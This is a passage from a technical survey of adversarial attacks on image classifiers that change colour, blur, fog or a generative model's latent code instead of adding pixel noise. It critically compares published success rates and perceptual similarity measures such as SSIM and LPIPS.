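The attack cAdv removes a picture's colours, then recolours it with a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs. The attacker optimises the colour hints that guide the network. Training on real photographs makes natural colours more likely, but Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) warn in *ColorFool* that badly chosen hints can severely distort the colours.

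An additive attack can also take colour into account. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* mentions a version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that replaces the norm with CIEDE2000, a formula for the visible difference between two colours. This changes only how the size of the noise is measured, and the attacker still chooses the noise for each pixel separately.

### Different colours for different regions

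People notice a purple face sooner than a purple curtain. ColorFool therefore starts with a segmentation network, which divides the picture into regions such as sky, wall and person. It works in Lab, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red (a) and one from blue to yellow (b). Lightness stays fixed, and each region gets its own random shift in a and b, under these rules:

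- People keep their colours.
- Vegetation stays between green and yellow.
- Sky and water stay between green and blue.
- Any other region can take any shift.

For example, if the pixels of a hedge have a-values from −40 to −10, the shift in a can range from −88 to 10. These limits keep the hedge on the green side of the a-axis, which runs from −128 to 127. The attack starts with small shifts and enlarges them until the classifier's label changes. It needs only the classifier's output. It can change little in a close-up portrait, because it can't recolour the person.

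ColorFool isn't strictly a functional attack, since it can shift the same green differently on a wall and on a hedge. The rules lowered its success rate only slightly. On ImageNet pictures, it changed ResNet-50's label 91.7% of the time with the rules and 94.8% without. The images computed on ResNet-50 also changed ResNet-18's label 34.8% of the time with the rules and 36.2% without. Images made with iterated sign noise changed ResNet-18's label 12.3% of the time, but that attack stopped at its first success on ResNet-50, so nothing pushed its images far past that network's decision boundary.

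Natural Color Fool takes its colours from real photographs. Yuan and colleagues built a library with 20 groups of colour distributions for each of 150 types of region. The attack draws a distribution for every type of region in the picture and mixes them in proportion to area. It then changes the picture's colours to match the mixture with

x' = T(x − m) + m',

where m is the picture's average colour, m' is the average of the mixture and T is a 3 by 3 matrix that matches the spread of the colours.

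With one channel, T is a single number. If the average is 0.4 in the picture and 0.5 in the mixture, and the standard deviation is 0.1 in the picture and 0.15 in the mixture, then T is 1.5. A pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.35 and a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.65. The regions determine which colours go into the mixture, but every pixel passes through the same formula, so pixels that had the same colour before the change still match afterwards.

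The attack tries 50 random mixtures and keeps the one that does best against a surrogate network. It then adjusts the nine entries of T by up to 0.2 each, using 15 gradient steps. It repeats all this ten times and returns the best result.

Yuan and colleagues computed adversarial images on ResNet-18 and tested them on other networks. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that each network misclassified, including those it got wrong without an attack.

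| Attack | ResNet-18 (surrogate) | VGG-19 | DeiT-S, a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 11.4 | 5.8 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 93.4 | 46.9 | 22.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 98.6 | 39.9 | 17.3 |
| cAdv | 100.0 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| ColorFool | 93.0 | 27.8 | 9.2 |
| ACE | 99.4 | 26.0 | 9.1 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.9 | 72.1 | 32.8 |

Natural Color Fool did slightly worse than the other attacks on the surrogate but transferred best. Yuan and colleagues attribute the better transfer to its greater freedom to change colours. The older attacks ran with their default settings, so the changes were not equally large or visible. The table therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from realistic colours and how much from larger changes.

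### Blur as a convolution kernel

In a blur attack, the attacker optimises the weights of a convolution kernel. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 soften the sharp edge in (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) to (0.1, 0.18, 0.82, 0.9). The same weights leave the two middle pixels of a smooth ramp, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), unchanged because each equals the average of its neighbours. A pixel changes more the further it is from that average, as at a sharp edge. Negative outer weights, such as −0.1, 1.2 and −0.1, sharpen the edge instead, to (0.1, 0.02, 0.98, 0.9).

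When one kernel filters the whole image, each weight affects every pixel. A weight's gradient is the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times the value of the neighbour that the weight multiplies. For the three-pixel image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) with gradient (3, −1, 0.5), and with the end pixels repeated at the borders, the gradients for the left, centre and right weights are 0.65, 0.55 and 1.05. Moving 0.1 of weight from the centre to the right changes the image to (0.23, 0.54, 0.9) and raises the loss by 0.05. The largest change to any pixel is 0.04. Additive noise with the same limit could raise the loss by 0.18.

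The 5 by 5 kernel attack of Nan and colleagues reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 96.7% to 9.6%. Accuracy fell less on a set of traffic signs, from 95.1% to 57.4%. Every kernel in the allowed range blurs the picture, so plain blur probably explains part of both drops, but the results don't include accuracy for the uniform kernel alone. The stated limit applies to each weight separately. Unless the software rescales the kernel, its weights can add up to anything between 0.375 and 1.625, so the attack could also darken or brighten the whole picture.

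*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) requires the weights to add up to 1. Its first version gives every pixel its own kernel, starting from the identity kernel, and keeps the largest weight at the centre. If three neighbouring pixels have values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the middle one can then take any value from 0.35 to 0.7, regardless of how the pixels around it are changed. This is close to noise with a limit set by the local contrast, and the pictures look noisy.

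Their main attack, ABBA, imitates motion blur. A second network separates the main object from the background, and the attack then shifts each in small steps along a straight line, as though it had moved while the camera's shutter was open. The attack then takes a weighted average of the shifted copies. The attacker optimises the direction and length of the two movements and the weights of the copies, but all pixels in a region share the same weights. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for images computed on Inception v3.

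| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, not optimised | 34.7 | 22.7 |
| ABBA, object only | 21.0 | 4.9 |
| ABBA, background only | 30.9 | 11.6 |
| ABBA, one movement for the whole picture | 62.4 | 29.8 |
| ABBA, separate movements | 65.6 | 31.2 |
| A kernel for every pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 |
| Iterated sign noise with momentum | 97.8 | 47.1 |

Blurring the whole picture mattered much more than moving the object and background separately. Sharing weights within a region made the blur look natural, but it also removed much of the attack's strength.

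Guo and colleagues then tested whether moving a camera could produce the blur. In a driving simulator, they computed a movement for each car, moved the camera along it and averaged the pictures taken on the way. The computed blur fooled Inception v3 97.6% of the time, and the camera's blur 85.3%. On three other networks, the success rate fell from 83–90% to 10–15%. A moving camera can't reproduce the optimised weights, which may explain the poor transfer. The simulator results include no random camera movements for comparison, so they don't show how much of the 85.3% came from choosing the direction.

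### Fog from a trained network

Fog whitens and blurs a picture. Mixing 30% white into every pixel raises a value of 0.1 to 0.37 but a value of 0.9 only to 0.93, so even simple fog changes dark areas most. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) train a neural network to make the whole change. The attacker optimises the network's weights once, over a set of training pictures, and can then apply the network to any new picture.

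The network was trained on about 3,700 clear road pictures and a similar number of foggy ones using CycleGAN, a method in which one generator adds fog and another removes it. Two discriminator networks are trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generators toward realistic results. The method also requires that adding fog and then removing it gives back the original picture, so the generator that adds fog can't replace the scene with a different one.

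The target is a model that predicts a car's steering angle, so there is no label to change. The attack instead adds this term to the training loss:

d − |angle for the foggy picture − angle for the clear picture|,

where d is the smallest deviation the attacker wants, set to 0.5 radians, or about 29°. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that training went differently with d at 0, 0.5 and 1. But d is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient of this formula. Either the software stops the term at zero, which the formula doesn't show, or the differences came from chance.

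A steering model called AutoPilot predicted angles in adversarial fog that differed from those in ordinary generated fog by an average of 1.09 radians, or 62°. For a second model, from Comma AI, the difference was 0.76 radians. The adversarial fog was no heavier, as measured by mean squared error. Both kinds of fog typically changed AutoPilot's pictures by about 55 brightness levels out of 255, so the steering errors came more from the fog's form than from its amount.

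Realism was harder to achieve. Ten people compared the generated fog with photographs of real fog, and on average about 48% found it real enough. Giving the steering term more weight in training made the pictures worse.

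## Changing the latent code of a generative model

The fog attack trains a network to redraw the image. An attacker can also take an existing generative network, keep its weights fixed, and change its latent code z, the numbers from which it produces an image.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Developers train the two together so that the decoded image resembles the original. The VAE in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, compresses a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 values to 4,096, a factor of 48.

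In its simplest form, the attack works as follows:

1. Encode the clean image to get a starting code, z₀.
2. Decode the current code and run the classifier on the result.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for every entry of the code.
4. Update the code, then return to the second step.

### Only what the decoder can produce

A small change Δz in the code changes the picture by approximately

Δx ≈ J·Δz,

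where J is the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each pixel value changes with each entry of the code. If g is the pixel gradient, then by the chain rule the gradient for the code is Jᵀg.

A simple decoder might turn two numbers, z₁ and z₂, into three pixels, (z₁ − z₂, z₁, z₁ + z₂), so it can produce only rows whose pixel values are evenly spaced. With the usual pixel gradient of (3, −1, 0.5), the gradient for the code is (2.5, −2.5). Raising z₁ by 0.01 and lowering z₂ by 0.01 changes the pixels by (0.02, 0.01, 0) and raises the loss by 0.05. The middle pixel gets brighter, even though that change alone would lower the loss, because the decoder can't change it independently of its neighbours.

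Noise with L2 norm ε can raise the loss by at most 2.28ε if it comes from this decoder, compared with 3.20ε if it is unrestricted. The decoder cannot produce the rest of the gradient, which lies along the pattern (1, −2, 1) and so brightens the outer pixels and darkens the middle one. If the loss depended only on that pattern, the gradient with respect to the code would be zero and the attack could not change the code.

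This small decoder is linear, so the same change in the code adds the same pattern to every picture, as with noise restricted to one frequency band. A real decoder is nonlinear and its Jacobian depends on the code, so the same Δz changes two pictures differently, and the attack is non-additive. At any one code, changing the Stable Diffusion decoder's input can move the picture in at most 4,096 independent directions, about 2% of those available to pixel noise, and these directions vary with the code.

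### The picture changes before the attack starts

The small decoder can't reproduce the clean image (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) because its pixel values aren't evenly spaced. The closest it can get is (0.183, 0.533, 0.883). Decoding the unaltered code therefore changes the middle pixel by 0.033, and there is no identity parameter that would leave the image unchanged.

Encoding and decoding real pictures also changes them, even without an attack. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) passed unattacked ImageNet pictures through the Stable Diffusion VAE. The average PSNR was 26.0, a typical change of about 13 brightness levels out of 255. This had little effect on the classifiers (the average "success rate" was 10.2%), but it uses up much of any pixel budget before the attack starts.

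### From GANs to diffusion models

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) describes an early attack of this kind that does not reproduce a clean image. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a random code into an image and is trained against a discriminator, as in CycleGAN. The generator also takes a label, so the attacker can set the label to 3 and search for a code whose image the classifier classifies as an 8.

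The search minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

- The negative logarithm of the target classifier's probability for the wrong label.
- A penalty on every entry of the code that moves more than a small distance from its random starting value. Without it, the search might always end at the same picture for each class.
- The negative logarithm of a second classifier's probability for the intended label. This discourages the search from turning the 3 into a real 8.

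Song and colleagues tried an untargeted version on two classifiers of digits with mathematical guarantees against L∞ noise of up to 0.1. For the stronger one, the guarantee meant that such noise could succeed on at most 5.8% of training images. They generated 1,000 misclassified pictures per digit, and people agreed with the intended label for 88.8% of them overall, but for only 57.3% of the 1s. These percentages measure how many of the misclassified digits were still legible, so they aren't comparable with success rates on given images. Song and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds, because it covers only noise added to existing images.

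They also treated noise attacks as a special case of their own attack. If the "generator" is just a list of test images and the attacker may add small noise to its output, the search becomes an ordinary noise attack.

*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) criticised attacks that search the latent codes of a fixed generator. Once a classifier has learned to label the generator's pictures correctly, the search can find no more adversarial images, and standard adversarial training quickly stopped the attack. The paper instead continues to train the GAN against the target classifier.

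Also in 2019, Stutz, Hein and Schiele studied "on-manifold" attacks, which change the code of an existing image by a limited amount. The manifold is the set of images the generative model can produce.

Later attacks replaced GANs with diffusion models. Developers train a diffusion model to remove noise from pictures, so it can turn pure noise into a picture in many small steps. Stable Diffusion takes these steps on VAE codes instead of pixels. To attack an existing photograph, the attacker encodes it and runs some of the steps backwards to get a noisier code. The attacker then changes that code, removes the noise and decodes the result.

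Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, trace this approach to ACA, a content-based attack from 2023. A later attack, DiffAttack, also disturbs the diffusion model's cross-attention, which links parts of the picture to words in the prompt. To preserve the layout, it keeps the model's self-attention, which relates parts of the picture to one another, close to its original state.

### How attackers make pixel noise transfer

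Most of these diffusion attacks are transfer attacks, so they are an alternative to methods for making pixel noise work on other networks. Noise from plain projected gradient descent tends to overfit the surrogate.

One remedy is momentum. The attack MI-FGSM keeps a running total m of past gradients and takes the sign of the total:

m ← μ·m + g/‖g‖₁, then δ ← δ + α·sign(m).

Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel alternates between 0.3 and −0.1. Plain sign steps would move the pixel back and forth. With μ = 1, the running total is 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, which stays positive, so the pixel moves steadily in one direction. Changes that help over many rounds are less likely to depend on small irregularities in the surrogate's loss.

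Another technique is input diversity. DI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing a gradient, so the noise doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Translation-invariant attacks get a similar effect by smoothing the gradient. The newer attacks BFA and P2FA target the surrogate's internal features, which other networks may share.

Attacks still transfer much less often between different kinds of network. In Pan and colleagues' tests, DI-FGSM noise computed on ResNet-50 made VGG-19, also a convolutional network, misclassify 75.8% of images, but made the transformer ViT-B misclassify only 18.4%.

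### Latent Transfer Attack

The Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) doesn't run a diffusion model. It uses only Stable Diffusion's VAE and changes the code directly, by minimising

−(average of L(c(t(Dec(z))), y) over random t) + λ·(average of max(|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| − ε, 0) over all pixel values i).

Here c is the surrogate, and t is a random resizing and cropping of the decoded image. The first term rewards a high classification loss. The second term is zero for pixel values within ε = 16/255 of the clean image and grows as they move outside that range.

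The attack resizes images randomly because the decoder produces pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, while most classifiers take 224 by 224, and the attacker doesn't know how the target will shrink them. Each of the 150 steps averages the loss over four versions of the picture, resized to between 224 and 288 pixels and cropped up to eight pixels off centre. This is another use of expectation over transformation, and it serves the same purpose as input diversity.

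Every ten steps, LTA also smooths the change in the code, z − z₀, with a small Gaussian blur. The blur shrinks an isolated change to about 62% of its size and leaves a change shared by a whole area almost untouched. It removes local artefacts that would otherwise build up.

LTA penalises changes above 16/255 instead of forbidding them because clipping a decoded image, unlike clipping additive noise, may give a result that no code can produce. In the three-pixel example with a budget of 0.02, clipping the decoded image gives (0.183, 0.52, 0.883). The decoder can't produce this row because it isn't evenly spaced, and encoding and decoding it again moves the middle pixel back to 0.529. No evenly spaced row lies within 0.02 of the clean image. Clipping the code doesn't help either, because changes of the same size in the code can change the pixels by a lot or a little.

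An attacker could still clip the decoded image and accept a result that no code produces. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, AdvFlow, that searches the codes of another kind of generative model and projects each image to keep its pixel changes within a budget.

### Better on transformers, not on convolutional networks

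Shaar and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images. The table gives success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The group averages exclude the surrogate, but the last column includes it.

| Attack | Four other convolutional networks | Four transformers | ViT-B/16 alone | All nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTA | 90.9 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 89.9 |
| BFA | 91.6 | 72.8 | 49.5 | 83.9 |
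| P2FA | 94.5 | 68.1 | 39.4 | 83.4 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0 | 41.9 | 29.4 | 51.1 |

Shaar and colleagues name P2FA as the best competitor, with an average of 83.4%, because they list BFA's average as 82.7%. BFA's nine results average 83.9%, so LTA's lead is 6.0 points instead of 6.5. The lead comes entirely from the transformers, since BFA and P2FA both did better than LTA on the other convolutional networks.

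With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA averaged 98.4%, compared with 79.3% for the best competitor. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 relies on simple features that other networks share. But LTA also changed the pictures far more in this test than in the others.

### A limit that didn't hold

If no pixel value changes by more than 16/255, the PSNR can't fall below 24.05. LTA averaged 22.3 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 22.0 with ResNet-152 and 18.8 with VGG-16, so at least some of its images, and probably most, exceeded the limit. A PSNR of 18.8 means a typical change of about 29/255, nearly twice the limit. The six pixel-noise attacks averaged between 25.0 and 27.0 with ResNet-50.

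The penalty was too weak to prevent this. LTA gives it a weight of 10, so it would add only 0.16 to the total if every pixel value were 4/255 over the limit, whereas halving the surrogate's probability for the correct label improves the other term by 0.69. The success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% for limits from 4/255 to 32/255.

LTA compares better on LPIPS. It scored 0.23, about the same as P2FA and lower than the other pixel-noise attacks, though DiffAttack scored lower still, at 0.12. In a small study, viewers judged 19% of LTA's images to be unmodified, compared with 57% of DiffAttack's.

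### Latent space or added components?

Shaar and colleagues also ran LTA without some of its parts. The table includes P2FA for comparison, and all its results use ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Random resizing | Soft limit | Smoothing | Success rate | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 96.8% | 19.9 | 0.37 |
| yes | no | no | 98.1% | 19.3 | 0.39 |
| no | yes | no | 96.5% | 20.2 | 0.36 |
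| no | no | yes | 82.0% | 23.0 | 0.20 |
| no | yes | yes | 81.9% | 23.1 | 0.20 |
| yes | yes | yes | 89.9% | 22.3 | 0.23 |
| P2FA | | | 83.4% | 26.9 | 0.23 |

Changing the latent code alone, without any of the three additions, had a higher success rate than the full attack. But the changes were very large, with a mean squared error about five times that of P2FA.

Smoothing made the changes smaller and lowered the success rate by about 15 points. Random resizing then raised it by about eight points. Without resizing, the smoothed attack succeeded slightly less often than P2FA, even though it still changed the pixels more. The lead of LTA in its standard form therefore depends on random resizing, which pixel-noise attacks also use.

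Shaar and colleagues didn't run a fair test, which would give pixel noise the same random resizing and smoothing and allow it the same amount of change. The best argument for using the latent space is that LTA matches P2FA on LPIPS and succeeds more often. However, LTA's mean squared error is nearly three times P2FA's, which weakens this argument.

### IDATA

IDATA is a diffusion attack whose main contribution is saving memory. To compute a gradient through 20 denoising steps, a program normally stores the intermediate results of all 20. Peak memory in one of Pan and colleagues' tests was 37.9 GB.

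IDATA makes each step reversible, so the program can recompute earlier results instead of storing them. It keeps two copies of the code and updates each in turn, using a noise estimate that the network computes from the other. Suppose the first copy is 2, the second is 3, and the network's noise estimate from the second is 4. The step adds a tenth of that estimate to the first copy, which becomes 2.4. To undo the step, the program runs the network on 3 again, gets 4 and subtracts 0.4, so it never has to invert the network. This reduced memory use to 13.1 GB but required extra computation.

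The attacker changes the code 20 denoising steps before the end, in 20 rounds of updates with momentum. The attacker uses a wavelet transform to change only the code's low frequencies, and the loss includes a penalty on LPIPS. The table shows the share of images misclassified, averaged over ten target networks, not counting the surrogate.

| Surrogate | IDATA | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
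| ResNet-50 | 62.7% | 60.9% |
| Inception v3 | 37.6% | 36.7% |
| Swin-B, a transformer | 65.0% | 64.2% |
| Mixer-B, neither convolutional nor a transformer | 56.6% | 55.2% |

For Inception v3, Pan and colleagues report 43.0% and 42.1%, but those averages include the surrogate despite their label. All the gains are below two points. For three of the surrogates, the best earlier attack was ACA, whose LPIPS was nearly three times IDATA's. DiffAttack's LPIPS was almost as low as IDATA's, even though IDATA has the advantage of optimising LPIPS directly.

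In Pan and colleagues' own test of IDATA's components, restricting the change to low frequencies lowered the success rate from 67.1% to 64.4% in the ordinary version and from 67.3% to 65.0% in the reversible one. This contradicts their claim that the restriction improves transfer. It did reduce LPIPS, so it might help if attacks with and without it were allowed the same visible change, but they didn't compare them that way. Making the steps reversible hardly affected transfer. Most of IDATA's success therefore comes from the diffusion attack with momentum that remains without either component.

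LTA and IDATA can't be ranked from their published results because the two papers report different success rates for the same attack. DiffAttack, transferred from ResNet-50 to ViT-B, succeeded on 29.4% of images in one paper and 51.2% in the other.

### Searching the code with queries

An attacker who can query the target doesn't need a surrogate. Chen and colleagues assume that the target returns its class probabilities. At each denoising step, their attack makes small random changes to the code, decodes the results and uses the probabilities the target returns for them to estimate a gradient.

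NES, one of the methods they adapt, measures the slope along each random direction u by trying it forwards and backwards. In the three-pixel example, the true gradient for the code is (2.5, −2.5). Along u = (1, 0.5), the measured slope is 2.5 − 1.25 = 1.25, which contributes 1.25·u = (1.25, 0.625). Along u = (0.5, −1), the slope is 3.75 and the contribution is (1.875, −3.75). After four queries, the average is about (1.56, −1.56), which points in the same direction as the true gradient. Estimates need more queries as the number of entries grows, so a compact code can reduce the number of queries.

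With 720 queries per image, the attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven networks to 12.1%, compared with 17.7% for the best transfer attack. Its images also had a better FID, a measure of how far the overall statistics of two sets of images differ, at 59.6 compared with 72.0. The query attack had an advantage in this comparison because it gets information about each target that a transfer attack lacks.

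Chen and colleagues also change the diffusion model's prompt. One version steers the denoising toward the class that the target ranks second, which lowered accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points. But this can add features of that class to the image, which makes the target's new answer less clearly wrong. Another version searches for a small change to the prompt's numerical code. With up to 60 queries per step for the main search, it lowered accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 points and raised FID by at most 0.7, but it needed more queries.

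Many services return only a label. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) showed how to search the codes of StyleGAN2, a GAN, under that condition. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, use an autoencoder and remove the reconstruction error with

x' = x + Dec(z) − Dec(z₀).

If z = z₀, the two decoded images cancel and the result is the clean image. In the three-pixel example, the earlier change gives (0.22, 0.51, 0.9), without the 0.033 error in the middle pixel. The attack is still non-additive under the definition used so far, because the attacker searches over codes and the same change in the code adds a different pattern to each image.

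Khine and colleagues argue that this formula raises the number of dimensions the attack can search from k to as many as 2k. Their proof lets both codes vary, but z₀ is fixed for a given image, so the search still has only k dimensions. The formula shifts the set of available images so that it includes the clean image.

The next table gives the average L2 distance of untargeted attacks on ImageNet. It compares the paper's main attack with whichever of four pixel attacks did best.

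| Target | 1,000 queries, pixels | 1,000 queries, code | 10,000 queries, pixels | 10,000 queries, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.0 | 7.3 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| DenseNet-121 | 20.1 | 8.4 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| VGG-16 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| ViT | 13.1 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |

Searching the latent code worked better on all four networks when queries were scarce. With 10,000 queries, pixel attacks found smaller changes on VGG-16 and ViT. One would expect this if the decoder makes the search easier but can't produce the smallest noise.

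For targeted attacks, Khine and colleagues claim changes six times smaller than those of the best earlier methods. On ResNet-50, that figure comes from a comparison with CGBA, the worst of the four pixel attacks at 10,000 queries. CGBA's distance was 77.9, against 12.8 for their attack. The best of the four reached 21.6, which is 1.7 times their distance. Their targeted attack may also need up to 50 gradient steps to find a starting code with the right label. They don't say which model supplies those gradients, and an attacker who sees only labels couldn't get them from the target model.

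## Measuring how visible a change is

Comparing latent-code attacks with pixel attacks by L2 distance assumes that changes of equal L2 distance are equally visible. This is roughly true for two noise attacks, since both make the same kind of change, but it works badly for a slight shift or recolouring, which can produce a large L2 distance. L2 distance also doesn't measure whether people would still give the picture its original label.

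### Two ways a norm can fail

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ask whether a limit on a norm is necessary and sufficient for two pictures to look similar. The limit is necessary if every picture that looks like the clean image falls within it, and sufficient if every picture within it looks like the clean image.

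A rotated and shifted picture can exceed the usual limits on change and stay recognisable. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 pictures, a dog and a horse, that Engstrom and colleagues had rotated and shifted. Both animals were still recognisable, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed in each picture, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87.

To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people, who chose one of ten labels for each picture. One group saw clean pictures. Another saw pictures attacked to fool only a network, and a third saw pictures changed by a similar amount to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct answers.

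| Images and size of change | Clean | Made to fool the network | Made to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ distance of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the L0 study, one researcher edited the digits by hand. Changing about 35 of the 784 pixels was enough to turn one digit into another, and people were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their answers for clean digits. In the other two studies, confidence fell to about 3 on a five-point scale. Many of those images had probably become unclear rather than convincingly changed into something else.

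The L2 and L∞ limits were also much larger than usual. The L2 limit of 6 was 12 times the one Maini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 was more than three times the common limit of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might not be fooled at lower limits.

### Why researchers still use norms

Norms are easy to implement and to study mathematically, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. Two research groups that use the same L∞ budget allow the same noise, so they can compare their results. They can also try to prove that no noise within the budget changes the label a classifier assigns. If a neural network computes the distance, the proof also has to account for that network.

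Goodfellow also argues that some norms are better than others at keeping pictures with the same label close together. In one handwritten-digit example, a 7 and a 9 are 19.9 apart in L1, 3.21 in L2 and 0.996 in L∞. Changing all 784 pixels of the 7 by 0.25 adds noise but leaves it readable, and moves it by 196 in L1 and 7 in L2. By those two norms, the 9 is closer to the clean 7 than the noisy 7 is. L∞ correctly places the noisy 7 closer, at a distance of 0.25.

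For testing a model, a limit that allows changes to the correct label is worse than one that excludes some harmless changes. If people would still give the original label to every image within the limit, every successful attack within it is a real mistake by the model. Leaving out shifts and recolourings makes the test incomplete, but its results are still valid. If the limit is so large that the correct label can change, adversarial training may teach the model to give answers that people would call wrong.

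### Structural similarity, colour distance and LPIPS

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two pictures one small window at a time. A common form is

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + a)/(μ₁² + μ₂² + a) · (2σ₁₂ + b)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + b),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants a and b, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009, prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the final result is the average over all windows.

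Suppose a window contains the row (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8). Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives an SSIM of 0.98. Raising and lowering alternate pixels by 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7) and an SSIM of 0.89. All four pixel norms are the same for both changes, but SSIM is lower for the second change because it disturbs the pattern.

SSIM is as sensitive to displacement as the norms are. Shifting the fine stripes (0, 1, 0, 1) by one pixel gives (1, 0, 1, 0), and the SSIM between the two is almost −1, the lowest possible value. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its rotated and shifted version. In another example, two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, higher than the 0.77 between one of them and its noisy copy.

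A perceptual colour distance compares the colours at each pixel position. In CIELUV, the colours (50, 20, 10) and (53, 24, 10) are 5 apart. Such a distance suits recolouring but not displacement, because a shift that is hard to see can still produce a large distance. If a shifted edge turns a black pixel white, the lightness at that pixel changes by 100, the maximum.

LPIPS compares pictures by their effect on a trained neural network:

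1. Run the network on both pictures and record the activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute.
2. At each position in a layer, scale the list of activations to length 1.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each difference by a weight and square it.
4. Average the results over all positions in the layer, then add up the layers.

LPIPS uses weights chosen to match people's judgements of similarity. The scaling turns activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same values, (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero. Activations of (4, 3) become (0.8, 0.6), and with weights of 1 their distance from the other two is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

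### Optimising the measure itself

An attacker can differentiate all these measures and add them to the loss. Sharif and colleagues did this with SSIM. In the L2 study, they fixed the distance at 6 for both CIFAR-10 groups but started one attack from pictures with high SSIM and the other from pictures with low SSIM. People's accuracy differed, 89% against 57%, which is evidence that SSIM measures something that L2 does not.

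Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the norm in the Carlini and Wagner attack with LPIPS. The attack fooled a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network on every image. Letting it displace pixels as well as add noise reduced LPIPS by a further 32%, and reduced the dissimilarity 1 − SSIM by 36% although the attack wasn't optimising it. The drop in 1 − SSIM makes it less likely that the attack was only exploiting a flaw in LPIPS, but Jordan and colleagues didn't ask people to look at the pictures.

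LPIPS is hard to rely on for adversarial images because it uses the same kind of network that these images fool. An attack may greatly alter the network's activations with a change people can hardly see, or barely alter them with a visible one. Bezirganyan (2023), in *Can perceptual similarity metrics be used to compare adversarial attacks?*, tested whether LPIPS could compare noise attacks and Wasserstein attacks on a common scale, and concluded that it could not.

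### Stronger attacks at a similar LPIPS

LPIPS scores have nevertheless been the main evidence that combining different kinds of change makes an attack stronger without making it more visible. Jordan and colleagues combined noise with displacement to attack a CIFAR-10 network they had trained on both. The table gives some of their results. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack, and higher values in the last two columns mean a larger perceptual change.

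| Noise limit | Displacement limit, in pixels | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1,000 | (1 − SSIM) × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8/255 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| 8/255 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Allowing displacements of up to 0.4 pixels lowered accuracy by 13 points and slightly reduced both perceptual distances. One likely reason is that the loss stops rewarding further change once the label is wrong. An attack that combines two kinds of change can reach that point sooner, with less noise.

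Noise and displacement also complement each other, because displacement changes pixels little away from edges. Jordan and colleagues derive the levels of contrast at which each one can change a pixel more than the other. With limits of 8/255 for noise and 0.4 pixels for displacement, noise can change a pixel more where neighbouring values differ by less than about 0.04, and displacement can do so where a horizontal or vertical neighbour differs by more than about 0.08.

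Laidlaw and Feizi ran a similar experiment with ReColorAdv and noise. They varied both limits and plotted the error rate and LPIPS for each combination. Adding one to the other made the attack much stronger but raised LPIPS only a little, and sometimes lowered it. For a given error rate, a combination gave the lowest LPIPS. With the limits from their main experiments, a noise-trained network was 50.6% accurate under ReColorAdv, 30.6% under noise and 8.9% under both.

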